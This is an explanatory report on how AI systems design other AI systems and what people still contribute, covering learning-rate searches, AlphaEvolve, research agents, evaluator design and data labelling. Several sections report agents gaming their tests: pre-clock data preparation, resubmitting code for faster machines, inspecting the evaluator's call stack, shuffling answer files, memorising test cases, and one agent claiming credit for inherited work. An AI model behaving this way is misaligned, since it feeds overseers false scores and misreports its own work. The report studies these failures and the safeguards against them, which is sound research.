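# What people still do when AI systems design other AI systems

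## How AI systems design other AI systems, and where people come in

Building an AI system involves many technical choices, such as which learning algorithm to use, how to connect the parts of the model, and how fast and how long to train it. For most of the field's history, researchers made these choices by hand, from experience and by trial and error. Increasingly, they use a computer program that produces many alternatives, tests them and keeps the best. The alternatives may come from random variation, from a language model (a system such as Gemini or Claude, which reads and writes text and code) or from an AI agent that runs its own experiments. The whole process, from choosing a goal to using the result, is a design pipeline. By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, while people still set the priorities.

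In the 1960s, long before AI systems were designing other AI systems, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report on the automation of AI research, quotes him. Most pipelines in use are far more modest, and each centres on a short cycle called the inner loop.

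### The inner loop on a small example

A neural network learns in many small steps. At each step the computer adjusts the network's internal numbers so that its errors shrink a little, and the learning rate sets how large the adjustment is. Large steps are fast but can overshoot, and small ones waste time, so engineers vary the rate as training goes on. Their plan for varying it is a learning-rate schedule. Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026), in *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, had a program search for good ones. They wrote a schedule as

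$$s(t) = \alpha \cdot \phi(t/T)$$

where $t$ is the current step, $T$ the total number of steps, $\alpha$ the base learning rate, and $\phi$ a curve between 0 and 1 that gives the schedule its shape. On an image-recognition task the search went like this:

1. Propose. The program draws random values for the few numbers that fix the curve, such as the length of the opening rise and the points through which the later fall passes. Each resulting curve is a candidate, and the part of the program that makes candidates is the proposer.
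2. Test. A second part, the evaluator, trains a small network for 1,000 steps with the candidate. It does this at 16 different base rates, ten times each, with different random starting points. It notes the lowest training error in each run and takes the median of the ten.
3. Keep. The program records the score and holds on to the best candidates.
4. Repeat. The cycle ran 3,600 times for each family of curves, and the image task alone used more than ten million training runs.

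In this study, each proposal was independent of earlier ones. Many searches instead make small changes to a candidate that did well, so each round builds on the gains of the last.

The best schedules rose for the first 10 to 30% of training and fell for the rest. Networks trained with them misclassified about 6.4% of the training images, against 9.2% with the widely used cosine curve. But a good score can be partly luck. Naganuma and colleagues also ran their search on a simple regression problem whose best possible schedule can be worked out mathematically. The winning schedules at first appeared to beat this optimum, which is impossible, but over 1,000 fresh runs they did slightly worse than it. Picking the best of 3,600 noisy results favours candidates that got lucky, and Naganuma and colleagues suspect that this, together with the skewed spread of scores on that problem, was the main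 reason for the impossible result.

A related danger is that a candidate does well only on the examples used to score it. The usual safeguard is held-out data, which is kept out of the search and used only to check its results.

### Four families of pipeline

The schedule search belongs to automated machine learning, or AutoML, which uses computers to do tuning that researchers would otherwise do themselves. Its best-known branch looks for network architectures, the patterns in which a network's layers connect. A survey of the branch, *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), divides the work into a search space (all the candidates the search can produce), a strategy for exploring it, and a way of estimating how good each architecture is. Estimation takes the most computation, because the straightforward method is to train every candidate in full. A later survey with the same main title, *Neural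 Architecture Search* (2023), covers shortcuts such as training a network briefly and extrapolating its learning curve.

Architecture searches mostly rearranged layers that experts had already designed. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) instead evolved whole learning algorithms from 65 operations at the level of high-school mathematics. Each candidate was a short program with one function to set up its memory, one to predict and one to learn. The population began as empty programs. In each cycle the system drew a handful at random, copied the best one, made a random change to the copy, such as adding an instruction or changing an input, and deleted the oldest program. The evaluator gave the learning function images with labels, which are correct answers usually supplied or checked by a person. It then scored the program's predictions on other images. On held-out images the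 best evolved program reached 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for a two-layer network designed by people. In a further experiment, Real and colleagues started from a working network and allowed very little training time. A falling learning rate evolved in all 30 runs, although nobody had put a schedule into the search. With ten times as much training, it appeared in 3 of 30 runs.

Random changes to code seldom help. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, Real and colleagues found only about one acceptable algorithm in ten million random programs. A language model that has learned from human code makes better guesses, so researchers began to use one as the proposer. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, in which the model reads two earlier programs in order of score and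 writes a third. The evaluator runs the new program and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer. FunSearch evolved single functions and needed around a million samples from the model. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor at Google DeepMind, which edits files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples.

In AlphaEvolve, according to Novikov and colleagues, a human defines "What?" and the system figures out "How?". *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. In one case, the goal was to speed up a program that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's language model. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for cutting the matrices into blocks. It worked on half of the matrix shapes that engineers had collected, and the other half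 was held out for testing. The new rule made the program 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Since Gemini models had proposed the changes, this was a small case of an AI system speeding up its own production.

Research agents, which are language models equipped with tools, go further by planning, coding, running and reporting experiments on their own. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes a minimal version, autoresearch, in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrites a single training file. Each version of the file trains a small language model for five minutes and is scored on how well that model predicts new text. *OPTScientist* (2026) uses four agents to search for new optimizers, the rules for updating a network's numbers at each training step. A theorist forms hypotheses, a designer turns them into candidate programs, an engineer compiles and tests the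 programs, and a reviewer decides whether to continue the search within its current limits or widen them. Some systems also write the paper at the end.

People still set up systems with this kind of autonomy. *RecRSI* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that develops recommendation algorithms for online shops and similar services. Researchers supply the initial code, the division of the data, the list of parts that the agents may edit, and a fixed procedure for training and testing.

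### The outer loop

The automated cycle sits inside a slower one, in which people set the goal, read the results and change the set-up. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides research on computer systems into five stages: formulating the problem, building a framework for evaluation, devising a solution, evaluating it, and writing it up. The paper's automated loop covers devising and evaluating solutions, which took a little over 40% of working time in a survey of 31 doctoral students. The researcher did the other three stages, and could also look at the solutions as they came in and steer the next round of prompts.

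FunSearch is a clear example of what human steering can add. Romera-Paredes and colleagues applied it to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a many-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, so that no three lie on a line. A constant describes how fast the largest such sets grow, and mathematicians had shown that it is at least 2.2180. The first search raised that bound to 2.2184. When the researchers read the winning program, they noticed that it treated the coordinates in symmetrical groups. They then restricted the search to symmetrical solutions, a much smaller space that let them reach higher dimensions. This raised the bound to 2.2202, for a total gain about five times that of the unaided search.

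People have seven main tasks in the outer loop, and the study of learning-rate schedules contains the first six:

1. Writing the test. Naganuma and colleagues chose training error as the score, and the median over several runs, so as to favour schedules that work from many starting points. Harder goals take longer to pin down: the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months refining what they asked AlphaEvolve for.
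2. Supplying the data, with labels where the task needs them. Here these were a public collection of small labelled photographs and a body of text.
3. Making the training choices. The text had no labels. Training on such data, with a goal computed from the data itself, is unsupervised training, and somebody still has to choose the model, the goal and the length of the runs. Naganuma and colleagues kept the runs short on purpose, because with enough steps most reasonable schedules end up about equally good.
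4. Setting the search space. They allowed eight families of curve and base rates between 0.0001 and 0.1.
5. Directing the search. When the most flexible family did badly, they gave it ten times as many candidates, saw that the gap remained, and concluded that it needed a better search method.
6. Interpreting the results. The program returned curves and scores. It took the researchers to observe that even the family with no built-in rise or fall had arrived at both, and to infer that these are general features of good schedules for neural networks.
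7. Approving the use of the result. Nothing in this study went into service. When AlphaEvolve produced a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, by contrast, engineers tested it on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and only then did Google adopt it everywhere.

The boundary between the loops can move. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve choose which earlier programs the model sees by a rule their designers fixed before the run. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) gives that choice to a coding agent, which looks up past attempts in a database and decides which to revisit and which to abandon. It also adds an optional second agent that, like a supervisor, reads the records of finished sessions and writes advice for later ones.

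### Three senses of "necessary"

People who disagree about whether a pipeline needs a person for one of these tasks often mean different things by "needs."

A person may be needed because the machine does the task worse. Novikov and colleagues found in 2025 that, for some sizes of matrix, AlphaEvolve discovered better multiplication algorithms when they gave it their own ideas to start from. Experiments can test whether people do a task better, but a better model can change the result, so any such claim should be dated. For example, designers used to choose the search strategy, but when Farahbakhsh and colleagues left that choice to the agent, their system matched or beat every rival running on the same language model in eleven standard tasks.

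In other cases, a person was needed to tell whether the machine had done the work well. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several evaluators in earlier research were open to reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Within the automated loop, a candidate that exploits such a flaw looks the same as a success. A more capable proposer doesn't fix the flaw and may find it sooner. Even a sound evaluator can leave gaps. When AlphaEvolve sped up a component of a language model, automatic tests compared the new code with the old on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that it was correct for all possible inputs. A second program could check this for some properties of code, but someone would still have to establish that the program checks for the right thing.

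Finally, some decisions may belong to people however skilled the machine is. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) report in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that the Dutch retailer Coolblue used AlphaEvolve to improve its demand forecasts. Coolblue's data scientists wrote a heavy penalty for forecasting too little into the score. Even if a program predicted sales better than anyone at the firm, the decision about how much surplus stock to accept to avoid empty shelves would still be Coolblue's. The same holds for the decision to put a result into service. A JetBrains director quoted in the article says, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision." A company can delegate such decisions to a machine, but it remains answerable for choosing to do so.

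A single task can need a person for all of these reasons. The person who writes the test for a pipeline may be better at it than the available models, may be the only one who can recognise when a high score doesn't reflect what the test was meant to measure, and may have the authority to decide what the system is for. A stronger model would remove the first reason but not the other two.

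## Turning a goal into a test the machine can run

An automated search improves whatever its evaluator measures, so somebody has to define "better" in code. In most pipelines, a person still does this. Google's AlphaEvolve cloud service includes the language models, the database of past programs and the software that writes the prompts. But according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, customers must design and build the evaluator themselves, because the right measure depends on their business.

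### What a person hands over

According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, an AlphaEvolve user supplies three things. The problem statement describes the goal in ordinary language and becomes part of the prompt. The initial program is a working solution, usually a naive one, that the model starts by changing. The evaluation function, or evaluator, can return several scores, and AlphaEvolve can't modify it. InfoQ (2026) reported that in the commercial version, this function runs on the customer's own machines and sends the scores back to Google.

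The problem statement helps the model make sensible guesses, but the evaluation function determines which ones are kept. If the two differ, the search will drift towards what the function rewards.

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, put this formally while describing their own search system, EvoTrias. In slightly simplified notation, the evaluator $J$ takes a candidate $x_i$ and returns

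$$J(x_i) = (v_i, f_i, \mathbf{m}_i)$$

where $v_i$ records whether the candidate is valid, $f_i$ is its score (larger is better), and $\mathbf{m}_i$ is a set of further measurements. When the budget runs out, the search returns the valid candidate with the highest score:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{i:\, v_i = 1} f_i$$

The measurements in $\mathbf{m}_i$ can show why a candidate did badly, but they don't affect which one wins, so everything the user cares about has to go into $v$ or $f$. A requirement belongs in $v$ if nothing could make up for breaking it. For example, a sorting program that loses items is worthless at any speed. Qualities that vary by degree, such as speed, belong in $f$.

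Since $f$ is a single number, a user with two aims has to set an exchange rate between them. One of the case studies by Cheng and colleagues concerned a program that reorders a table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier work from one row to the next. Their score was

$$f = 0.5 \times \text{hit rate} + 0.5 \times \frac{1}{1 + \text{runtime}}$$

where the hit rate is the share of text the model can reuse. Under this formula, cutting the runtime from 1 to 0.5 is worth as much as raising the hit rate by about 17 percentage points. The rate also depends on the unit of time, so a switch from seconds to milliseconds would change which program wins. In another case study, on spreading work evenly across chips, Cheng and colleagues struggled to decide how much an even spread should count against the time needed to compute it. They gave the two equal weight.

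### A test for "train this small model faster"

Suppose an engineer wants to speed up the training of a small network that sorts photographs into ten classes. The current training program takes 100 seconds to reach 94% accuracy. The engineer's first evaluator starts a clock, calls the candidate's training function, waits for it to report 94% accuracy on a file of 1,000 labelled photographs, and stops the clock. The score is 100 divided by the number of seconds, so the current program scores 1 and a program twice as fast scores 2. A search could raise this score in at least three useless ways.

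The simplest way to exploit the test is to skip the training. The candidate supplies the accuracy figure, so a function that reports 94% after a hundredth of a second scores 10,000. The engineer can fix this by adding a correctness check, in which the candidate must hand over the trained network and the evaluator measures its accuracy with code that the candidate can't alter. A network below 94% is invalid, however quickly it trained.

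A candidate could still pass by training on the 1,000 test photographs, and then do badly on others. So the engineer adds hidden cases, which are photographs that neither the candidate nor the proposer can read. The evaluator scores each network on these, and the engineer keeps a further batch as held-out data.

The last trick is to do work before the clock starts. The clock starts when the evaluator calls the training function, but the computer has to load the program first, and a candidate can do most of its training while it loads. A time limit on the whole process prevents this. The evaluator starts every candidate from scratch, times it from launch until it delivers the network, and stops any candidate that takes longer than, say, 120 seconds.

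The repaired test still puts no limit on memory, and a candidate that happens to run on a faster machine gets a better score.

Several of these tricks appeared in 2026 in tests on a very similar task. The goal was to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, as quickly as possible on a single chip. Several leading language models worked on it as research agents, starting from some of the fastest programs already published. All of them tried to change what the clock measured, which is called specification gaming or reward hacking. The most successful model also found a real improvement, which was to train on shrunken images first and full-sized ones later. But in various runs it also prepared data before the clock started, resubmitted nearly identical code in the hope of landing on a faster machine, and added an untimed pause to let the chip cool.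 Most of its measured gain disappeared when people audited the best program and timed it again under stricter rules.

Much of this gaming came late, after the model had declared its work complete and received an automatic message to keep improving. In its notes, the model separated "genuine" speed-ups from some of the tricks, so it seems to have recognised a difference. But reading the notes would not have replaced the audit, because the model also counted the early data preparation as a real achievement and, in one final report, took credit for features of the program it had started from.

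### How eleven mathematicians found out what they wanted

Unlike the engineer in the example, many users don't know their goal from the start. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* is the most detailed study so far of how they work it out. A team at Google DeepMind spent nine months building a new interface for AlphaEvolve with experts inside the company. It then recruited 11 outside mathematicians, all faculty or senior researchers at leading universities in the United States and Europe. Some rarely wrote code. After a 45-minute introduction, each had three months of unrestricted use, on problems of their own choosing in combinatorics, geometry and probability. They shared a message channel with the developers and gave a long interview after three or four weeks. The team logged every experiment, more than 2,300 in total, and two researchers independently sorted the interviews and messages into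 themes.

The interface lets a user begin with a short description. An AI assistant drafts the problem statement, the initial program and the evaluation function, and the user can edit all three or ask for changes. A quick trial run shows the scores and a picture of the result before the user commits to a search that may last days. In the company's own tests, both the users' descriptions and the assistant's drafts were sometimes wrong at first.

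Most of the mathematicians typed in something brief, then reviewed and corrected what the assistant made of it. They often launched a search just to see where it went, then stopped it, changed the set-up and started again. One participant's record for a single problem starts with a series of short runs, followed later by runs of several days.

An exchange between a participant and the developers shows what these changes involved. The problem was to cut all the edges of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts in many dimensions) as possible. The score counted hyperplanes, so the search had no way to tell whether a set of six was close to becoming a set of five. The participant asked about partial scores. A developer suggested giving credit to five hyperplanes that cut almost all the edges. The participant objected that in this kind of problem, cutting 99% of the edges is very different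 from cutting all of them, and the developer proposed a heavy penalty for each edge missed. One simple version of that idea would be to minimise

$$h + \lambda u$$

where $h$ is the number of hyperplanes, $u$ the share of edges they miss, and $\lambda$ the size of the penalty. With $\lambda = 50$, five hyperplanes that miss 1% of the edges come to 5.5 and beat a complete set of six. With $\lambda = 200$ they come to 7 and lose. The right penalty depends on how much a near miss is worth, and here only the mathematician could say.

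Sometimes people had to change the whole request. The kissing number problem asks how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. Experts inside Google had found that AlphaEvolve did better when they asked for a program that searches for an arrangement within a time limit than when they asked for the arrangement itself. The team built such lessons into the assistant's instructions.

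The study calls this process intentmaking. Users worked out what they wanted, and how to specify it, by trying things on the system. They also did sensemaking, an older term for interpreting complex data, which here means finding out what the search has produced and whether the progress is real. They went back and forth between the two, learning about their mathematical problem and about how AlphaEvolve behaved at the same time.

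Reward hacking was among the most persistent of those habits. One winning program defined a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Another participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Participants seldom caught this by reading code, since a candidate program could be more than a thousand lines long. They checked the score chart, where a string of gains no larger than rounding error suggested that the progress wasn't real. They also inspected the object the program had built, such as a set of points or a graph, and pictures of it. Some added a second score, such as a count of broken rules, as a cross-check. They also let searches continue after a good result, partly to rule out false positives.

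A second AI system, the critique agent, checked each set-up for loopholes the developers had seen before. It caught common ones before the search began, and the participants found it useful, but new hacks still appeared during the runs. According to the study itself, the evidence that such aids work is limited. The study also had no comparison group, covered a single system in a field where computers can check many results, and did not charge participants for computing time. It is weak evidence of how much any one tool helps experts, though it is good evidence of how they arrive at a workable test.

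### Advice from computer systems research

Cheng and colleagues drew their advice from about a dozen searches for better algorithms in areas such as scheduling and networking. They had a language model sort the failures in 420 search records. About a third were programs that crashed or ran out of resources, and roughly half were searches that stalled or kept repeating themselves. The smallest group was programs that ran but were no real advance, including cases of reward hacking and overfitting (success on the test cases only). These failures are probably the most dangerous because the others are easy to notice.

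They recommend varied test cases, including unusual ones, to guard against overfitting. In one search, they looked for a rule for running jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can withdraw at any moment. When they tested candidates on a single pattern of availability, the rule they got did worse on other patterns. To guard against reward hacking, they recommend combining several measures, such as correctness, speed and robustness, and adding tests designed to break programs that exploit the scoring. In a search for better teams of AI agents, some candidates scored highly by skipping a required stage of the work.

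A thorough test is slow, though, and a search may need to run it thousands of times. Cheng and colleagues suggest a cascade in which a rough cost estimate weeds out the worst candidates, a simulator tests the survivors, and only the best few run on the real system. The early stages must still capture whatever matters to the problem, or the cascade will discard good candidates before they reach the thorough test.

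### Who should direct, propose and judge

Hidden test cases help only if the agent proposing candidates can't access them. Many systems leave the evaluator's source code where a coding agent can read it, and some instruct the agent to do so. Ai and colleagues measured the effect of this access in a wider study of who should make three decisions in a search. To "govern" is to choose which earlier candidates to build on and when to change direction, to "propose" is to write the next candidate, and to "judge" is to decide whether it is valid and how well it scores. In EvoTrias, a conventional program governs, a coding agent proposes, and a private evaluator judges. People define the task and the test but make none of the three decisions during a run.

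The agent's freedom helped it propose changes. Ai and colleagues used EvoTrias to improve OR-Tools, Google's open-source software for scheduling and similar problems. Its roughly 680,000 lines of code are too much for a single request to a language model, so the agent had to explore the code and decide which functions to change. The evaluator compared each modified solver with the original on 300 problems, and a score of 0.5 meant that the two were equally good. After 50 rounds the score was 13.2% above that level, and a separate search on 60 of the problems gained 16.9%. When the same agent revised its own work for 50 rounds without EvoTrias directing it, it gained 4.6% and 2.2% respectively. Each search used the same problems to choose the winner and to measure the gain, so the figures don't show how well the changes would work on other problems.

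The search went worse when the coding agent was free to direct it. Ai and colleagues compared EvoTrias with a version in which the agent also chose what to build on, which lessons to record and when to change course. Each version ran three times on two tasks: packing 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii, and writing a filter that removes noise from a changing signal (called Signal Processing). On the filter task, the governing program led to a score of 0.760, against 0.639 for the agent. On circle packing the scores were 2.634 and 2.625, a gap smaller than the spread among the agent's own runs. The agent-directed version also used 19 to 28% more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), because it reread an ever longer history. It also narrowed the search early, developing fewer than two of the four starting directions on average, while the governing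 program continued with nearly all of them.

This seems to conflict with the results of AgentDiscover, which gave the same choice to a coding agent and matched or beat its rivals. But AgentDiscover was compared with whole systems that differed from it in many ways. Ai and colleagues changed only who directed the search, so their test, though small, isolates the effect of that choice better.

For judging, they ran three set-ups on the filter task, each with and without access to the evaluator's code. They ran CORAL, an earlier system in which coding agents both direct and propose, with one agent and with four. They scored the final programs on the original five test signals, on new signals of the same kinds, and on a set that included new kinds of signal and new types of noise. Each figure below is the mean of three runs.

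| System | Proposer could read the evaluator | Original test | New signals, same kinds | New kinds of signal and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | Yes | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, one agent | No | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | Yes | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| CORAL, four agents | No | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Yes | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | No | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

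Access raised scores by an average of 0.093 on the original test but only 0.009 on the unfamiliar signals, so about nine-tenths of the gain did not transfer. With four-agent CORAL and with EvoTrias, access made the final programs slightly worse on the unfamiliar signals, so choosing programs by their original scores alone would have meant picking the wrong ones.

One of the programs worked out which of the evaluator's five signals it had received and applied a procedure tuned for that signal. According to comments in the code, the tuning was done against the evaluator's fixed test cases. The program also set its last output equal to the last input, which removed one of the errors the evaluator counted. It scored 0.809 on the original test and 0.688 on the unfamiliar signals. A program from a protected run estimated the noise afresh from each input and scored 0.719 on the original test and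 0.730 on the unfamiliar signals.

Single-agent CORAL is the exception in the table, because it kept a gain of 0.066 on unfamiliar signals. Ai and colleagues explain that an evaluator's code contains both the scoring rule, from which the proposer can learn what makes a good filter for any signal, and the fixed test cases, which it may memorise. EvoTrias therefore publishes the goal, the constraints, the meaning of each measurement and the time limits, but keeps the evaluator private. Its prompts forbid the agent to look at the evaluator, and a layer of software blocks attempts to open the files. On circle packing, access to the evaluator changed the score by less than 1%, which makes sense because the task consists only of the one arrangement being tested.

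These results come from the developers of EvoTrias, and the transfer test covers only one task. The size of the effect may well differ elsewhere, but one would expect the same direction whenever the test cases are a small sample of what the user cares about.

### Catching the hacks that get through

Blocking access to files may not be enough, because a candidate program runs alongside the evaluator and can inspect the code that is running. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports a case from a task about moving data cheaply between cloud regions. A program written by Gemini 3.5 Flash inspected the chain of function calls that had led to it, looked for names such as "eval" and "runner", and tried to use those functions to score its options in private. The researchers found such programs by reading them. The best legitimate programs scored about 0.01 and the cheating ones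 usually exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. This cutoff worked because they had already read enough programs to know how high legitimate scores went, but it would also have discarded a real breakthrough that scored above it.

An agent that can run code can exceed the limit on how many candidates it may test by scoring some outside the official evaluator. In *AlgoEvo*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) cross-checked evaluation counts and discarded any run in which the agent had done this.

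People can't read every candidate when there are thousands, so some teams give that job to a second model. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, have a separate agent read each candidate after scoring and decide whether it solves the problem or exploits the test. Candidates that fail this review can't become parents in the evolutionary search. Otherwise, a cheating program with an inflated score would be copied until its descendants filled the population. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a review that happens before the code runs, used while training a model to do machine-learning engineering. Some versions of the model had been shuffling the sample answer file and submitting it. A judge model now reads the code first, and suspected cheating receives a penalty of 0.5.

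There is no general rule that stronger models cheat more, but nothing in the results reported here suggests that the problem will fade as models improve. Ishibashi and colleagues found that better models cheated more on the circle-packing task. *Frontis-MA1* reports the problem particularly in its smaller models, when they faced tasks that were too hard for them. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), warns against pooling such figures because the rates depend on the task, the tools and the chance to see the scoring code. In one comparison it cites, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, and a version with further training by reinforcement learning (reward for successful outcomes) did so in 13.9%. That suggests that training matters as well as ability.

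### When a model writes the test

Models already do much of the work of writing evaluators. In the AlphaEvolve study, an assistant drafted evaluation functions for mathematicians who could not have coded them, which made the work much easier to begin. Other systems search for evaluators automatically.

*Janus* (2026) is meant for problems where the real test takes too many resources to run often. Somebody still has to decide what that test is, but a language model writes small programs that predict how a candidate would do in it. The system adjusts the programs' numerical settings to fit an archive of real results, checks how well the programs rank candidates, and passes the errors back to the model, which writes better programs. Checking the programs against real results exposes wrong predictions, at least for candidates like those already tested.

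*MEMENTO* (2026) uses a test that is less well grounded. It searches for programs that control an agent through a task, but first it evolves the evaluator that will score them. A language model writes several evaluators, and the system applies them all to the same recorded attempts. A model then judges the results several times, and the system keeps the evaluator that the majority favors. Voting removes some random error but can't remove a mistake that all the judgments share, which is a real possibility when they come from similar models.

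A search will find the weak points of a learned evaluator, just as it finds those of a hand-written one. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how researchers searched for inputs that would make a language model respond unsafely, using a second model to score the responses. The search found inputs so strange that they also confused the scoring model, which began to mark safe responses as unsafe. The search then favoured those inputs. The researchers switched to a judge that compares responses with one another, which was harder to fool.

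An evaluator written by a machine is itself a candidate that has to be evaluated. Another model can do that, but then that model has to be evaluated too. The chain can end in a measured result, as in *Janus*. Where such a result exists and somebody has agreed that it is the right one, people may have little left to do. The mathematicians had no such result, so they could check the evaluator only by looking at what it rewarded and asking whether that was what they wanted.

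Weighting competing aims raises the same difficulty, and Cheng and colleagues suggest two ways to spare people from calculating the weights themselves. A system could show a researcher pairs of solutions, one faster and one fairer, and infer the weights from the researcher's choices. Or it could start from a few examples the researcher considers good and work backwards to a score that would favour them. In both cases a program would write the formula, but it would still be based on the researcher's preferences.

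## Collecting and labelling the data

The engineer who wanted to train a photograph sorter faster needed 1,000 labelled photographs to score the candidates. Test labels are one of several kinds of human-made data that a design pipeline uses.

### Where human-made data enters

Suppose a company wants to automate the search for a better model that answers questions about contracts. The model first learns from a large amount of ordinary text that people wrote for other purposes. It then learns from examples made for the job, such as a question about a lease with a lawyer's answer. Natural Instructions, an early collection of such examples, contained 61 tasks with human-written instructions and 193,000 worked examples, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

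The company needs another set of questions with agreed answers to rank the candidates. A wrong label in this test can make the search choose the wrong model, whereas one in the training examples usually makes a model slightly worse.

Some qualities, such as clarity, have no agreed answer to check against, so lawyers read two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A machine may predict preferences accurately, but only people can confirm its predictions, because a preference label records what somebody wants.

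For harder work, experts write complete tasks with marking schemes. A task might require the model to search forty contracts for every clause that a new law has made void. Models that are supposed to act also practise in reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces with files, software and a program that checks the result. The model attempts each task many times, and training strengthens whatever it did on the successful attempts.

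### How many labels a comparison takes

A test set is a sample of all the questions a model might face, so every score is partly luck. If a candidate would answer a share $p$ of all such questions correctly, its score on $n$ randomly chosen ones has a standard error (the typical size of the luck) of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true accuracy is 90% and it is measured on 1,000 examples, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the score will fall within two standard errors of the true accuracy, between 88.1% and 91.9%.

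Now suppose two candidates differ by half a point. If the company tests each on its own sample, the luck in both scores adds up, and the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. For the gap to equal two standard errors, the company needs

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{(0.005/2)^2} = 28{,}800$$

examples for each candidate, or 57,600 in all. Even then, a real gap of half a point would clear the bar only about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below the real one as above it. For a gap half as large, the number of examples is four times as great.

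Testing both candidates on the same examples is much cheaper. With separate samples, one candidate may happen to get easier questions. With a shared sample, the difficulty is the same for both, and only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong separate them. If these make up a share $d$ of the test and the gap is $\delta$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}}$$

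Two versions of one program tend to fail on the same questions. If they differ on only 2% of questions, with the better version right on 1.25% and the other right on 0.75%, about 3,200 examples are enough to detect the difference. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would differ on 18% of questions, and roughly 28,800 examples would be needed. A search that picks the best of thousands of candidates needs a further allowance, because some candidates will score well by luck.

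### What experts cost

At 100 dollars an hour and one minute per label, the 57,600 labels would cost 96,000 dollars and the shared test about 5,300 dollars. But a hard question about a contract may take a lawyer an hour, and at an hour per label the shared test alone would cost 320,000 dollars.

An industry now supplies such people. Mercor, one of several competing suppliers, is a San Francisco company founded in 2023 that recruits professionals to write and judge material for model developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 614 million dollars, according to a financial document summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91% of this, roughly 560 million dollars, came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. About two thirds of Mercor's revenue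 goes to its contractors.

Mercor's payments to contractors have grown quickly. In February, Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), citing Business Insider, reported that the company was paying more than 1.5 million dollars a day and had over 30,000 contractors. That averages about 50 dollars a day each, so the work must be occasional for most of them. By July, Mercor was paying more than 4 million dollars a day, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to 20 Bn*, which cited Bloomberg.

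The contractors include doctors, lawyers, writers, programmers, financial analysts and researchers with doctorates. Some earn up to $100 an hour, according to Minfin, and the jobs range from tutoring in Japanese to teaching xAI's chatbot Grok about internet memes. Business Insider interviewed more than 60 data labellers around the world, many of whom described the work as monotonous, chaotic and sometimes morally draining, even when it paid thousands of dollars a month.

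Brendan Foody's *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. Foody has an interest in the claim because he runs Mercor, which had just raised 750 million dollars at a valuation of 20 billion. The spending so far fits his argument. Mercor also relies heavily on AI, and spends three times as much on running models as on its employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). That comparison appears to leave out the contractors, who receive most of the money.

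### Models as judges and filters

The most common way to reduce the need for human labels is to have a language model do the judging. According to Toner and colleagues, AI developers do this on a massive scale to filter training data, grade solutions and carry out safety training. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that filters can remove as much as 90% of the raw text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. No group of people could read that much, but people can define what the filter should keep and inspect samples of what it kept and discarded.

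Models can also supply preference judgments. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared human and synthetic preferences on equal budgets. Synthetic preferences produced good results at a small fraction of the cost, but the gains soon levelled off. Human preferences needed more than ten times the budget to match or beat them on helpfulness, and did not catch up on summarising within the budgets tested. The practical advice is to start with synthetic preferences and pay people where the potential for better results is worth the cost. The model that wrote the synthetic answers had only 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the results may differ with a stronger one.

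*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) describes a model that improves by training on material it generates itself. The paper concludes that when answers can't be checked, the quality of the reward model that judges them limits how much the model can improve.

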